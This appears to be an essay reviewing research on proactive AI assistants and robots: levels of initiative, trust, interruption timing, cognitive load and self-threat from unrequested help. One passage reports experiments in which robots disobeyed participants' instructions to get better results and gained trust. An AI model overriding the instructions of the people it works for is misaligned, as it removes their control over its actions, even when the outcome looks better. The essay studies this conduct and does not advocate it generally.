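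Across both projects, participants rated the notifying robot as more competent (p = .028) and more reliable (p = .020) than the robot that acted for them. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the level of initiative had no effect. The advice was equally good at every level, so the reliability ratings can't all have been accurate.

The researchers also report that the notifying robot scored higher than the reactive one on competence across both projects, but their test statistic and p-value don't match. They give t(19) = 2.00 with p = .036, when a two-sided test would give about .06. The evidence from the nesting box alone is much stronger (t(19) = 4.46, p < .001).

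How the levels compared depended on the project, with F(3,38) = 8.25 (p < .001) for competence and F(3,38) = 3.95 (p = .015) for reliability. These were the significant differences within each project:

| | Nesting box | Candle holder |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived competence | Notifying above reactive; notifying above acting | Notifying above acting |
| Perceived reliability | Notifying above reactive | Notifying above acting; reactive above acting |

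The reactive robot did badly on the nesting box but caught up on the candle holder. Kraus and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the projects differed in difficulty. People probably had a good idea of how to build a nesting box, so asking the robot seemed like unnecessary work, while an unrequested notice could confirm what they already thought. The candle holder was hard enough to make asking worthwhile. The second is that people took longer to learn what the reactive robot could do. The proactive robot showed them from the beginning, but people with the reactive robot had to find out by asking, and many may not have done so until the second project.

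The experiment can't separate these explanations, because everyone planned the nesting box first. The candle holder also wasn't very hard. Participants rated the mental load from its difficulty at 2.48 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.94 for the nesting box.

Kraus and colleagues recommend both notifying and suggesting as more trustworthy than acting. Their data support this for notifying but not for suggesting, because the suggesting robot, which asked for approval before acting, did not differ significantly from any of the others on competence or reliability.

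Apart from any effect of control, notifying may also have done well because it produced the longest conversations, with four turns. The researchers suspect that people accept proactive behaviour more readily when they can talk it over. An experiment with the same number of turns at every level could test this.

Overall trust did not differ significantly between the levels. Kraus and colleagues attribute this to the short session, which gave affect-based trust little time to develop. The small groups are another likely reason. With ten people in each of two groups, a difference must be about 1.3 standard deviations for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and that is very large for this kind of research.

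Kraus and colleagues also wanted to study the timing of the robot's help. In one project, the robot spoke at fixed steps, eight seconds after the screen appeared, and the buttons stayed locked until then so that nobody could choose first. In the other, it spoke if a participant had neither chosen an option nor asked for help within twelve seconds. Because the buttons unlocked after eight seconds, this method treated four seconds of inactivity as a sign of uncertainty. The manipulation check showed no difference between the two methods, and the researchers dropped timing from the analysis. They concluded that delay alone is a poor trigger for offering help, because people pause for many reasons.

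When the results were split by gender, the levels differed significantly only among the women, who had also reported less experience with do-it-yourself work. Inexperienced people may be more sensitive to how help is given, but this comparison included only about five women per level.

The most important limitation is that the robot was never wrong. Acting still did worse under these conditions, which were the most favorable to it. The experiment can't show how much worse it would have done if the robot had occasionally made a wrong choice, such as the nail gun, and moved on to the next screen.

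### Advice before or after a decision

Kraus and colleagues present their result as consistent with two earlier robot studies, but both of those tested something different.

In the experiment by Rau and colleagues, 48 students at Tsinghua University in Beijing imagined that their yacht had caught fire in the Atlantic. They had to make ten decisions, such as what to take onto the life raft and whether to scare off a shark or wait quietly. Each student first made the decisions alone, then went through the scenario again with a remotely controlled robot. The low-autonomy robot waited for the student to decide and then gave its opinion, and the student could reconsider. The high-autonomy robot gave its recommendation first, and the student could accept or reject it.

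Students changed more of their initial decisions to follow the high-autonomy robot, which averaged 5.40 on this measure, compared with 4.88 for the low-autonomy robot (p < .001). Trust in the high-autonomy robot was lower, at 4.19 compared with 4.61 on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .084).

Kraus and colleagues cite this as evidence that people trust a reactive robot more. However, both robots made suggestions, one before the student's decision and one after it. The low-autonomy robot gave unrequested advice, so it wasn't reactive in Kraus and colleagues' sense. The high-autonomy robot didn't act for the student, who could veto everything it proposed.

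The trust questionnaire was also narrower than the one in the nesting box study. It measured faith, such as whether people would believe the robot over themselves when unsure. Perhaps students had less faith in a robot that spoke before they had worked out their own answer, but found its answer harder to ignore. They may also have been reluctant to reverse a decision they had just made in front of the low-autonomy robot, which would lower its influence for reasons unrelated to trust. A designer who looked only at how often people followed the robot would have preferred the version they trusted slightly less.

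The other study, by Peng and colleagues in 2019, compared three levels of initiative in a robot that helped people make shopping decisions. At the low level, the robot only answered requests. At the medium level, it checked whether the person wanted help before giving any, and at the high level, it made recommendations without checking. According to Kraus and colleagues, the medium level was the most helpful.

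Whether this result favours a medium level of proactivity depends on the scale used. Peng and colleagues treated an unrequested recommendation as high proactivity, while Kraus and colleagues class it as a suggestion, one of their two medium levels. The shopping study therefore supports asking whether someone wants advice over giving it unasked. It provides no evidence about a robot that buys the item.

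### A tutor that solves the exercise

In *Does It Affect You?*, Kraus, Betancourt and Minker (2022) applied the four levels to teaching, with the same type of small humanoid robot as tutor. Students had four minutes to solve each of ten puzzles. Each puzzle showed ten shapes, five that belonged to a group and five that didn't, and students had to work out the rule. In one puzzle, a shape belonged if it had as many borders as elements inside it. The researchers analysed data from 37 of the 40 students they recruited.

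The reactive tutor gave hints on request. The notifying tutor said that help was available and asked whether the student wanted a hint. The suggesting tutor gave the hint without asking. The tutor at the top level stated the rule and selected the answer on the screen.

Average trust was 5.80 out of 7 for the reactive tutor, 5.70 for notifying, 5.77 for suggesting and 5.26 for acting. The researchers write in the abstract that highly proactive behaviour "harms trust", but they report no significant difference in trust between the levels. Acting had the lowest average, which fits the nesting box result, but with groups this small the gap could be due to chance. Students rated only the acting tutor as significantly more active than the reactive one, so those who got notifications or suggestions may hardly have seen their tutor as proactive.

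In one round, the tutor stepped in when software detected signs of confusion or frustration in the student's face, such as a lowered brow. In the other, it stepped in at a moment picked at random from three set times. Among the nine students whose tutor acted for them, the face-triggered version was harder to understand (p = .035). Students who frowned at a puzzle may not have seen why the robot then solved it.

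These students also reported concentrating more on the puzzles when the face-triggered tutor acted (5.37 compared with 4.56), though the difference wasn't significant (p = .063). Kraus and colleagues speculate that the students trusted the robot less and therefore checked its answers more carefully. If so, losing trust would have helped them learn, but the researchers measured neither checking nor learning.

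### A robot that clears the table

The household study had a much larger sample of 163 people, with an average age of 41. They watched videos filmed from the user's point of view, with an actor thinking aloud, and chose how to respond whenever the video paused. Four groups had a robot that stayed at one level throughout. For a fifth group, Kraus and colleagues chose the level they considered most socially appropriate in each scene.

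The scenes differed in how welcome help should have been. In one, the user leaves a newspaper on the table to answer the phone, having said aloud that they haven't finished reading it. In another, the drink the user asked for is out of stock. In the last, the user leaves an empty bottle on the table. The researchers recorded how often people went along with the robot:

| Robot | Groceries | Unfinished newspaper | Missing drink | Empty bottle |
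|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 65% | 74% | 81% |
| Notification | 97% | 41% | 87% | 81% |
| Suggestion | 96% | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| Acting for the user | 88% | 20% | 63% | 88% |
| Chosen for each scene | 93% (suggestion) | 54% (none) | 93% (notification) | 93% (acting) |

Going along with the robot meant different things at different levels. People had to ask a reactive or notifying robot for help and say yes to a suggesting robot, but they only had to let an acting robot act.

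The most surprising result involved a newspaper that the user still wanted to read. Only 20% of participants let the acting robot take it away, but 65% asked the reactive robot for help with it. Kraus and colleagues suggest that people change their minds more readily when they feel in control. A simpler explanation may be that the video stopped and showed a short menu that included the robot's help, and people in a study about a robot may want to see it do something.

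With the missing drink, notifying worked better than suggesting, by 87% to 50%. The notifying robot mentioned that there were other drinks, while the suggesting robot had to propose a particular one without information about the user's taste. Throwing away an empty bottle requires little information about the user's preferences, and in that case acting did at least as well as the other fixed levels. A low level of initiative therefore seems most useful when the assistant can detect a problem but lacks information about which solution the user would like. This is often true of a calendar assistant, which can detect that two meetings clash but not which one matters more to the user.

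The bottom row also gives a sense of how noisy these percentages are. In each scene, the robot in that row behaved exactly like one of the others, yet the two robots' rates differ by 3 to 11 percentage points. Some of this difference may reflect what people had experienced in earlier scenes.

Kraus and colleagues subtracted each person's general tendency to trust machines from their trust in the robot. At the end, the adjusted scores averaged 0.43 for the robot whose level varied, between 0.11 and 0.15 for the reactive, notifying and suggesting robots, and −0.22 for the robot that always acted. The robot's strategy had a significant overall effect on trust, both after the newspaper scene (p = .040) and at the end (p = .047), but no two strategies differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers conclude that matching the level to social expectations increases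 trust, which goes further than their results allow. Participants also rated the varying robot as less adaptive (5.29 out of 7) than the robot that always made suggestions (5.92).

People who dealt with the acting robot trusted it more at the end than after the newspaper scene (p = .029). The bottle scene may have helped, since this time the robot did something the user wanted. Satisfaction followed a different pattern from trust. On average, it was highest for the suggesting robot (5.34) and lowest for the notifying (4.76) and acting (4.77) robots, though there was no overall difference between the strategies.

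### Why the results differ

In all three studies that included a robot acting without approval, trust was lowest or close to lowest when the robot did so. In the nesting box study, acting scored significantly lower than notifying on two components of trust. In the other two studies, acting had the lowest average trust. These fairly consistent results suggest that people trust a robot less when it acts without approval, but all three studies come from overlapping teams using much the same questionnaires.

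The results for the lower levels are less consistent. Notifying was clearly better than waiting for a request in the nesting box task, but made almost no difference to trust for the tutor or the household robot. This may be partly because "notification" meant something different in each study. In the nesting box study, people could ignore the robot's notices. The tutor asked, "Do you want me to give you a hint?", which interrupted the student and required an answer before the tutor gave any help. This is closer to the shopping study's "medium proactivity".

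The value of asking for help also varied. Students stuck on a timed logic puzzle had good reason to ask the tutor, and the reactive tutor did well, as the reactive robot had with the candle holder. Notifications probably help most when people wouldn't think to ask, either because the task seems easy or because they don't know what the assistant can do.

Systems that acted also differed in how much control they left the user. The household robot told people what it was about to do, and they could stop it. The robot in the nesting box study selected an option and went straight to the next step. On the old ten-level list, a robot that people can stop is at about level 6, and one that only reports its action is at level 7. None of the studies compared these two approaches directly, although designers of real assistants often have to choose between them.

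The stakes were low in every study, but lowest in the household study, where participants lost nothing if the robot cleared away an actor's newspaper.

However, *The influence of robot autonomy on sense of control and trust* describes four online experiments in which robots generally gained people's trust by disobeying them to get them a better result. Participants told a robot which of several boxes to collect for points, and some of the robots could disobey. The researchers measured trust with a game instead of a questionnaire.

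Disobeying an instruction seems more presumptuous than choosing a screwdriver, so this result is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of robots that act on their own. People may have reacted differently because only the box-game participants could compare the robot's choice with their own. They had already chosen, so they could see that the robot had improved on their choice. In the nesting box study, the robot chose first, so although people saw its high scores, they never found out whether they would have picked the same tool. If this explanation is right, an assistant that acts without asking should show the user what would have happened otherwise.

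### Volunteering information and taking action

The four-level ladder mixes two kinds of help: volunteering information, which changes what the user knows, and taking action, which changes something in the user's affairs. Notifications are the first kind, but a suggestion can be either. The household robot's suggestion was an offer to do something, while the tutor's was a hint the student could use or ignore.

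So far, volunteering information does not seem to reduce trust much. Students trusted the tutor that gave unrequested hints (5.77) about as much as the one that waited (5.80). *User-centred Proactive Dialogue Modelling for Trustworthy Conversational Assistants* (Kraus, 2022) describes a mental-health chatbot that people used for daily check-ins over three days. One version sent push notifications and sometimes changed the subject. Users rated it somewhat more reliable than the reactive version (4.58 compared with 3.74), but the difference was just short of significance (p = .057).

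Providing information can also do harm. The high-autonomy robot in the yacht scenario only talked, but it still changed more decisions than the robot that spoke second. Other researchers have found that offering help can threaten people's sense of competence as much as acting does. Information is also sometimes harder to take back than an action. A calendar assistant can restore a meeting it moved by mistake, but it can't make colleagues forget a dentist's appointment it announced while the user was sharing their screen.

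Even so, actions usually need stricter limits, because they can affect people who never agreed to deal with the assistant. Company documents on how language models should behave treat actions and information differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists ways to reduce the damage from a model's errors. For actions, these include "controlling side effects" and "staying within bounds". For information, they include expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make "their own informed decisions", so providing information is itself partly a safeguard against the model's mistakes.

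The model doesn't need to ask about everything. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that a model working as an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. If a user asks for a free half-hour with a colleague, choosing between 10:00 and 10:30 is a detail, but cancelling the colleague's other meeting to make room is a side effect. On the same page, OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. A proactive assistant has many more opportunities to break that commitment than one that waits for questions.

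*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its general-access models, places a more general limit on action. It tells Claude to prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight over being helpful when the two conflict. Some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit the document.

Kraus concludes from earlier research that people in most settings want to stay in control and expect little initiative from an assistant at first, but may accept more as they get to know it. His thesis tests assistants that adjust how much initiative they take to an estimate of the user's trust. A simpler approach would be to start with notifications and let users decide which kinds of action no longer need their approval. Someone might soon let an assistant decline obvious spam invitations, but never let it reschedule a client meeting.

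## Timing, interruption and task performance

How much a notification disrupts a user can depend heavily on when it arrives. Horvitz's rule raises the threshold for acting when the user is busy, but it doesn't explain why interruptions cause harm or how software can detect a better moment. Research on interruptions, much of it older than language models, explains the harm fairly well. Detecting the right moment is harder, and recent studies of language-model assistants have had mixed results.

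### What an interruption costs

Someone working out a travel budget has to keep track of the running total, which receipts they have counted, and what comes next. If a message about a calendar clash appears, they have to put all this aside, take in the message, and then reconstruct where they were. *Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that such interruptions lead to more errors, longer completion times and a greater sense of effort. Even a brief or expected interruption can be disruptive if it comes during a demanding part of the task or makes the person switch to a different kind of work.

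An interruption is more disruptive when the person is holding more in working memory. Someone who has just written down a total has little to reconstruct afterwards. In 2005, Iqbal, Bailey and colleagues found that mental workload falls at the boundaries between subtasks, which makes these good moments to interrupt. Designers of writing and coding assistants still rely on this finding, and on a 2000 study of instant messages by Czerwinski, Cutrell and Horvitz.

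Timing can also affect trust. According to Lepine and colleagues, people see a system as more competent when its help arrives at a suitable point in the task, and perceived competence is one component of trust that questionnaires measure.

An assistant can't observe a user's working memory, so it has to judge when to interrupt from what the user does. Finishing a sentence or saving a file suggests that a subtask has ended. Interrupting then does little harm, but the user may not need anything. A long pause or an error message suggests that the user is stuck and probably needs help, but interrupting at that point isn't always best, because the user may lose a half-formed solution.

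### A programming assistant that waits for a pause

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Need Help?*, built a programming assistant that used simple timing rules. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and sat in a chat panel beside the code. If the programmer was idle for 5 seconds, it posted three suggestions, each with a one-line summary that the programmer could open or ignore. It then waited at least 20 seconds after the last suggestion, interaction or chat message before posting more. If the programmer started coding again before the suggestions were ready, the assistant didn't show them.

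Under a separate rule for errors, the assistant offered help immediately when a programmer ran code that failed, because someone looking at an error message is not in the middle of writing code. The researchers chose the 5- and 20-second timings after trying the system with four people.

They then recruited 65 students, who each programmed for 20 minutes with a proactive assistant and 20 minutes with a reactive one, in random order. The tasks included extending the code for an online store and analysing a year of sales figures. Everyone had the same reactive assistant, but each student used only one of three proactive versions:

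- The standard version made suggestions, which students could copy into their code.
- The preview version could also show how a suggestion would change the student's code, and make the change if the student agreed.
- The persistent version waited 5 seconds instead of 20 between suggestions and showed five at a time instead of three.

Chen and colleagues measured performance by running tests on the students' code. They also asked students to rate each assistant's usefulness from 1 to 10, and counted how many rated the proactive one higher.

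| Proactive version | Increase in tests passed, compared with the reactive assistant | Students who preferred the proactive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18% | 90% |
| Preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 11.6% | 47% |

All three increases were statistically significant, but the differences between them are much less certain because each figure has a margin of 5 to 6 points either way. The difference in preference is clearer. The persistent version was significantly less popular than both the standard (p = .005) and preview (p = .03) versions, and students called it "distracting" and "annoying".

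The persistent assistant helped people pass more tests, but fewer than half preferred it to an assistant that never interrupted. A company that tracked only code quality would have missed this problem.

The persistent assistant may have been annoying because its frequent suggestions drew students' attention even when they had no use for them. In the activity logs, students with the persistent assistant opened 9.5 suggestions per task and copied 2.1, or about one in five. Students with the standard assistant opened 6.4 and copied 3.1, or about half. These differences weren't statistically significant.

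But frequency may not be the whole explanation. In the persistent version, Chen and colleagues also removed the prompts that guided the model's suggestions, so the suggestions may have been worse as well as more frequent. An experiment that changed only the waiting time could separate the two effects.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that only the proactive assistant could read the student's code. One student described the reactive assistant as "pretty useless" because it lacked any context. Some or even most of the improvement may therefore have come from access to the code rather than from the assistant volunteering help.

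Students could also press a button to request suggestions from the proactive assistant. They did so an average of 1.7 times per task with the standard version and 2.9 times with the preview version, so some of the "proactive" help was requested. The experiment shows that the assistant as a whole was useful. Measuring the value of offering help unprompted would have required a comparison with a reactive assistant that had the same access to the code and the same button.

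### Quicker to understand but more disruptive

Pu and colleagues looked at disruption more closely in another 2025 programming experiment. Eighteen programmers each used three versions of an assistant. One responded only to prompts, one also stepped in by itself, and one stepped in while showing signs of its presence in the editor.

Programmers took less time to interpret proactive help than help they had asked for. They also found both proactive versions more disruptive than the prompt-only one (Z = 3.44 and 3.10; values above about 2 are unlikely if there is no real difference). The presence cues didn't significantly reduce the disruption.

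These results are compatible, because interpreting help and returning to work afterwards are separate tasks. A programmer who asks a question has to compose it, wait, and work out how the answer applies to the code. An unrequested suggestion about the line on the screen may require less of that work, but it arrives while the programmer is thinking about something else. Presence cues could make the assistant's behaviour easier to follow without helping the programmer recover a lost train of thought. But the experiment had only 18 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

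### Offering help after a commit

Both experiments gave people set tasks in a research setting. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied professional developers during their normal work. They gave Fleet, a code editor made by JetBrains, a feature that suggested ways to improve the quality of the developer's code.

The researchers first watched seven developers use a prototype that offered help unprompted while they were formulating requests or editing code. Several wanted help later, after a commit (recording a finished set of changes in the project's history). One said that writing code and optimising it were separate activities, and that a review should wait until the code felt ready. Developers also disliked it when the chat panel opened by itself, so the researchers replaced this with a small notice that people could open or dismiss.

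In the main study, 15 developers used the revised feature for five working days and completed the surveys. Usage logs, which covered 18 machines, recorded 229 offers of help at three kinds of moment:

| When the assistant offered help | Number of offers | Developer opened the help |
|---|---|---|
| After a commit | 155 | 52% |
| After a vague request to edit code | 35 | 46% |
| After the developer rejected an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% |

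Developers actively dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a rejected edit. One said these offers felt "like advertisement". Kuo and colleagues use the older research on workload to explain the pattern. Once developers have committed their changes, they no longer have to keep them in mind, so they can attend to a review. While they are still writing code, an offer competes with the code for their attention.

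The figures only partly support this explanation. A developer who has just asked for an edit is also in the middle of a task, yet developers opened 46% of the offers made at that point, nearly as many as after a commit. The rate was much lower only when they had just rejected the AI's work. They may have been busy, but they may also have decided that the AI didn't understand the problem. If so, another offer from it would have been unattractive at any time.

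The offers also differed in content. After a commit, the assistant offered to review the changes, and after a rejected edit, it offered an explanation or an alternative. A stricter test would have the assistant offer the same review at both moments.

The experiment with students provides a little supporting evidence. Chen and colleagues recorded students explicitly rejecting only six suggestions, five of which were to make the code more efficient or better organised. The developers in Kuo and colleagues' study often welcomed similar suggestions after a commit. Advice about tidying up code may be a nuisance while someone is trying to get it to work but useful soon afterwards. However, the students had a time limit and knew that the task emphasised correct code, so they had little reason to tidy it up.

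Like Pu and colleagues, Kuo and colleagues found that proactive help was quicker to interpret. Developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to accept or copy a suggestion when the assistant started the chat, compared with 101.4 seconds when they started it themselves (p = .0016).

Good timing alone probably doesn't explain a gap this large. In the reactive chats, 42% of the suggestions were example snippets that developers had to adapt, compared with 15% in the proactive chats, where most suggestions were patches ready to apply. The statistical test is also meant for naturally paired observations, but the researchers sampled the chats at random to make the groups equal in size. Developers may also decide quickly either because a suggestion is easy to understand or because they barely checked it.

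Kuo and colleagues relied on developers' own reports for evidence on performance. They collected no source code, to protect privacy, and did not measure whether the code got better. About two-thirds of developers said the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster, although only 27% rated the suggestions as reliable.

### What a pause can mean

The programming assistants could use errors and commits as signals. Writing has fewer such events, so writing assistants often depend on pauses, and a writer can pause for many reasons. Kraus and colleagues concluded from their nesting box experiment that a delay alone is a poor reason to offer help. More recently, *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) described a one-week study of 16 employees at a large software company.

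Participants set up their own AI "partners" for a writing task. One partner might supply evidence for the writer's claims, and another might raise objections. Participants also chose which kinds of event should trigger each partner and described when it should help, such as when an argument presents only one side.

The system then waited for one of three events: a pause of 5 seconds, the end of a sentence followed by a second of inactivity, or selected text left untouched for 5 seconds. When one occurred, a language model read the draft, the writer's goal and the last 15 seconds of keystrokes, and decided whether any partner's situation applied. If so, a small tag with the partner's name appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds unless the writer clicked it. Writers who opened a suggestion could ask the partner to make the change.

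Across 66 writing sessions, participants received 1,100 of these tags and ignored 58% of them.

| Event | Tags shown | Ignored | Asked the partner to write or revise text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 660 | 64% | 12% |
| End of sentence | 295 | 56% | 29% |
| Text selected | 145 | 35% | 54% |

Writers used the help more often when the event that triggered it gave a clearer indication of what they were trying to do. Selecting a sentence is close to asking for advice on it, so help after a selection is almost requested. A pause gives much less indication of what the writer wants. One participant described pauses caused by writer's block, when a partner could help carry the thought forward, but another pointed out that a pause can equally be a sign of concentration.

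In the system's second step, a language model checked the context before any tag appeared. This should have reduced the ambiguity, but participants still ignored nearly two-thirds of the tags that followed pauses. The model may have misread the draft, but the draft may also have contained too little evidence, since a writer who is stuck can produce the same text and keystrokes as one who is composing the next sentence in their head.

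Participants ignored most of the help, yet on average they rated its timing 7.85 out of 10 and its helpfulness 8.11, so not every ignored tag should count as a failure. They could keep typing, and they liked that tags stayed at the edge of the screen and disappeared by themselves. One participant was annoyed when a partner stayed silent at what seemed a perfect moment to speak. If interruptions are unobtrusive enough, users may prefer an assistant that offers help too often to one that misses their needs.

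That conclusion applies more to a faint tag than to a message the user has to answer. It is also based entirely on ratings, interviews and logs. Zhang and colleagues did not assess whether participants wrote better or faster, and they had no comparison group. All participants had used AI for writing before, and the researchers told them to keep confidential work out of the system, which probably excluded some of the writing that mattered most to them.

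### Extra information in an answer

An assistant can also interrupt someone who has just asked it a question. Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot how to project a company's future cash flows, and the chatbot also explains how to choose similar companies for comparison. Both are part of valuing a company, but the analyst now has to decide whether to switch to the new topic. Lepine and colleagues call this proactive because the analyst didn't request the additional information, though it is a borderline case, like volunteering a train's arrival time.

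Lepine and colleagues asked 34 finance professionals to carry out a complex valuation with GPT-4o. They measured performance by the quality of the participants' work on individual subtasks, which gave them 1,178 observations, and compared it with estimates of two kinds of cognitive load. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the subtask, and extraneous load comes from the way information is presented, for example when an answer is cluttered or off topic.

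The researchers estimated both from the task and the chat transcripts, which avoided interrupting participants with questionnaires about their workload. They broke the valuation into subtasks, had 87 other finance professionals correct the breakdown, and built a map of related financial concepts. Software could then estimate how far an answer strayed from the subtasks in the analyst's question. However, this method doesn't measure mental effort directly, and an expert may skip an irrelevant paragraph with almost no effort.

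Greater use of AI-generated content was associated with better work (coefficients of 0.32 to 0.35), and extraneous load with worse work (−0.47 to −0.49). The coefficient for intrinsic load was only about −0.15, so a poorly organised conversation predicted poor work much more strongly than a difficult subtask did. Among the specific behaviours the researchers examined, the strongest predictor of a decline was the model changing the subject to a different subtask.

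AI content helped about as much when extraneous load was high as when it was low. An answer can therefore contain something useful while the rest of it makes the task harder. Designers can make an assistant both helpful and quiet if it can leave out the parts that don't bear on the current step.

Less experienced professionals gained more from AI content, but they also had larger losses when extraneous load was high. Beginners often don't know what to ask, so they have the most to gain from proactive help, but they may also be the least able to tell which parts they can ignore.

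These findings are associations, and some of the causation may run the other way. An analyst who doesn't understand a subtask may ask a confused question, get a rambling answer and then write a poor section of the report. Lepine and colleagues found some evidence that confused questions lead to rambling answers, since extraneous load in a question tended to carry over into the answer. They found no reliable effect of answers on the questions that followed. An experiment could settle this by giving some analysts the same answers with the digressions removed.

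### Teams working against the clock

Time pressure makes it harder to judge when to offer help, because people in a hurry have more use for a good hint but less time to deal with a bad one. In *Exploring The Impact Of Proactive Generative AI Agent Roles*, Mukhopadhyay, Salubre and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 people who solved digital escape rooms together in person. Participants played without AI, with a "peer" agent that proposed ideas and answered questions, and with a "facilitator" agent that offered summaries and ways to organise the group.

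The researchers compared how the groups performed and how they worked together. The peer sometimes helped with a timely hint or reminder, but it also interrupted the group's work, increased the workload and led people to rely on it too much. The facilitator gave light support and had little effect on the results.

The agent that contributed more to solving the puzzles also disrupted the groups more. This may be hard to avoid, because a new idea is useful only if people stop to consider it, while a summary takes less attention and changes less. The experiment is also small, with only 24 players. Players in the same group share one result, so there are far fewer than 24 independent measures of performance.

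### What better models could change

Chen et al. and Lepine et al. used GPT-4o, and the writing study used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much stronger models have since replaced both. Some findings depend heavily on what those models could do, while others depend more on how people's attention works.

Of these findings, the size of the performance gains is the least likely to hold as models improve. A better model should make fewer irrelevant suggestions and write more working code, so the gain over a reactive assistant could grow, but it could also shrink because the reactive assistant would improve too. If an agent could build the whole online store by itself, the number of passed tests would be a poor measure of how well it helped a programmer.

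Faster models would also help with timing. The writing partners took about eight seconds to produce a suggestion after the tag appeared, long enough for a writer to have moved on. Chen and colleagues' assistant had to withhold suggestions that arrived after the programmer had resumed coding. A faster model could offer help during short breaks that these systems missed.

Better models may also go off topic less often, which would remove much of the extraneous load that Lepine and colleagues associated with poor work. This improvement isn't guaranteed, because a more capable model can also generate more suggestions, and each may be correct but belong to a different step of the task.

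It will be harder for an assistant to tell what a pause means. Even the human outsiders in Wang and colleagues' test of group conversations usually missed the best moment, presumably because they couldn't tell what the participants were thinking. An assistant could learn a user's habits over time or use other signals, such as where the person is looking, but these methods require monitoring the user more closely.

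The difficulty of resuming a task after an interruption should change least as models improve, because it comes from the limits of human working memory. Even an excellent suggestion can make someone forget the number they were about to write down. A better model can only make interruptions more worthwhile or avoid some of them.

Chen and colleagues' persistent assistant was probably unpopular because of both the quality and the frequency of its suggestions. People might tolerate five suggestions at a time if most were excellent, but they would still have to read them. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a current model and varying quality and frequency separately.

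More capable agents may also change which moments matter. Chen and colleagues' rules depend on the programmer typing most of the code and on pauses in typing indicating something about the programmer's state of mind. If an agent writes the code, there are fewer pauses to detect. The agent then interrupts mainly when it finishes, gets stuck or needs a decision, and the person may be busy with something unrelated. Some people prefer an agent to work while they are away, which avoids interruptions but leaves them with more to check when they return. The agent could also hold its less urgent questions until the person finishes what they are doing, if it can tell when that is.

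## Why correct help can still be unwelcome

An assistant can offer correct help at a good moment and still annoy the person it is helping. Suppose a consultant is preparing slides for a client, and an assistant offers to draft them. Its slides might be excellent, but the offer implies that the consultant needs help. Psychologists use the term self-threat for the feeling that receiving help casts doubt on one's competence or independence.

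### Help between colleagues

People generally want to see themselves as good at their jobs and able to do them on their own. Someone who asks for help has already decided that they need it, but an unrequested offer suggests that somebody else has noticed a problem. This is unpleasant if the task matters to the person's self-image, and they can defend themselves by rejecting the help or deciding that the helper isn't much good.

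Reciprocity may add to the discomfort. When people ask a colleague for a favour, they usually expect to return it one day, but an unrequested favour can leave them with an obligation they never agreed to.

Harari, Parke and Marr tested this account in four studies of help at work. According to Maryland Smith Research's *When Helping Hurts the Helpers and How to Avoid It* (2021), two were experiments with imagined scenarios, one asked workers about their own experiences, and one took place among consultants at a multinational firm. In all four, employees were more likely to feel threatened by unrequested help from higher-status colleagues, and they thought less of the helper as a result. Marr says peers can also provoke this reaction, but a junior employee who offers to help the boss does not. Interruption alone probably doesn't explain why unrequested help is unwelcome, because then the helper's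 status wouldn't matter much.

*The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) reports an experiment with 199 software developers in which unrequested help increased self-threat only when the agent was more competent than the developer. Better models should make fewer pointless suggestions, but this result suggests that they could also make users feel less competent.

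### Harari and Amir's experiments

Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, compared AI helpers with human ones. They asked 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a client presentation as part of a consulting team. Some participants imagined asking for help, while others imagined a message popping up that said, "Hey, let me help you with this." The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor.

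Participants then rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), such as that the helper made them question their competence. The average of these ratings was their self-threat score:

| Helper | Requested help | Unrequested help |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |
| Both combined | 2.10 | 2.76 |

Most of the overall increase in threat came from the human helper. With ChatGPT, threat rose by only 0.33 points (p = .015), about a quarter of a standard deviation. Every average was well below the scale's midpoint of 4, so the typical participant disagreed that the help was threatening.

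The gap was smaller for ChatGPT partly because participants found its help more threatening than a colleague's even when they had asked for it. Harari and Amir suggest that reciprocity makes it easier to accept help from a colleague but not from an AI. Another possibility is that people worry about what others will think of them for using AI. One of the five statements is that the participant will probably lose status for having used the helper's ideas, and someone could agree with that about ChatGPT no matter who started the conversation.

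In a second experiment, 571 people imagined using a presentation tool called PPointAI. Average threat was 2.47 when they asked for help, 2.93 when the tool asked whether it should work on some ideas, and 2.84 when it produced a draft without asking. Both kinds of unrequested help were significantly more threatening than requested help but did not differ significantly from each other (p = .518).

In this scenario, people were less willing to accept unrequested help than requested help, but they were still fairly willing on average. Willingness averaged 4.88 out of 7 for the unrequested offer and 5.08 for the unrequested finished draft, compared with about 5.4 for requested help, which is inferred from the study's overall average.

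### Expertise and identity

Self-threat should be strongest when people care about being good at the task. *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024), a scenario experiment with 135 people, found that unrequested help raised self-threat more when the task was important to the user's identity. A novelist might welcome unrequested help with a tax form but resent it when writing a chapter.

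Users can find help unwelcome in just one part of a task. In *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026), one writer welcomed an assistant's suggestions about phrasing but said that seeing its unrequested ideas for themes felt as if "my territory was invaded". Other writers in the study welcomed the ideas.

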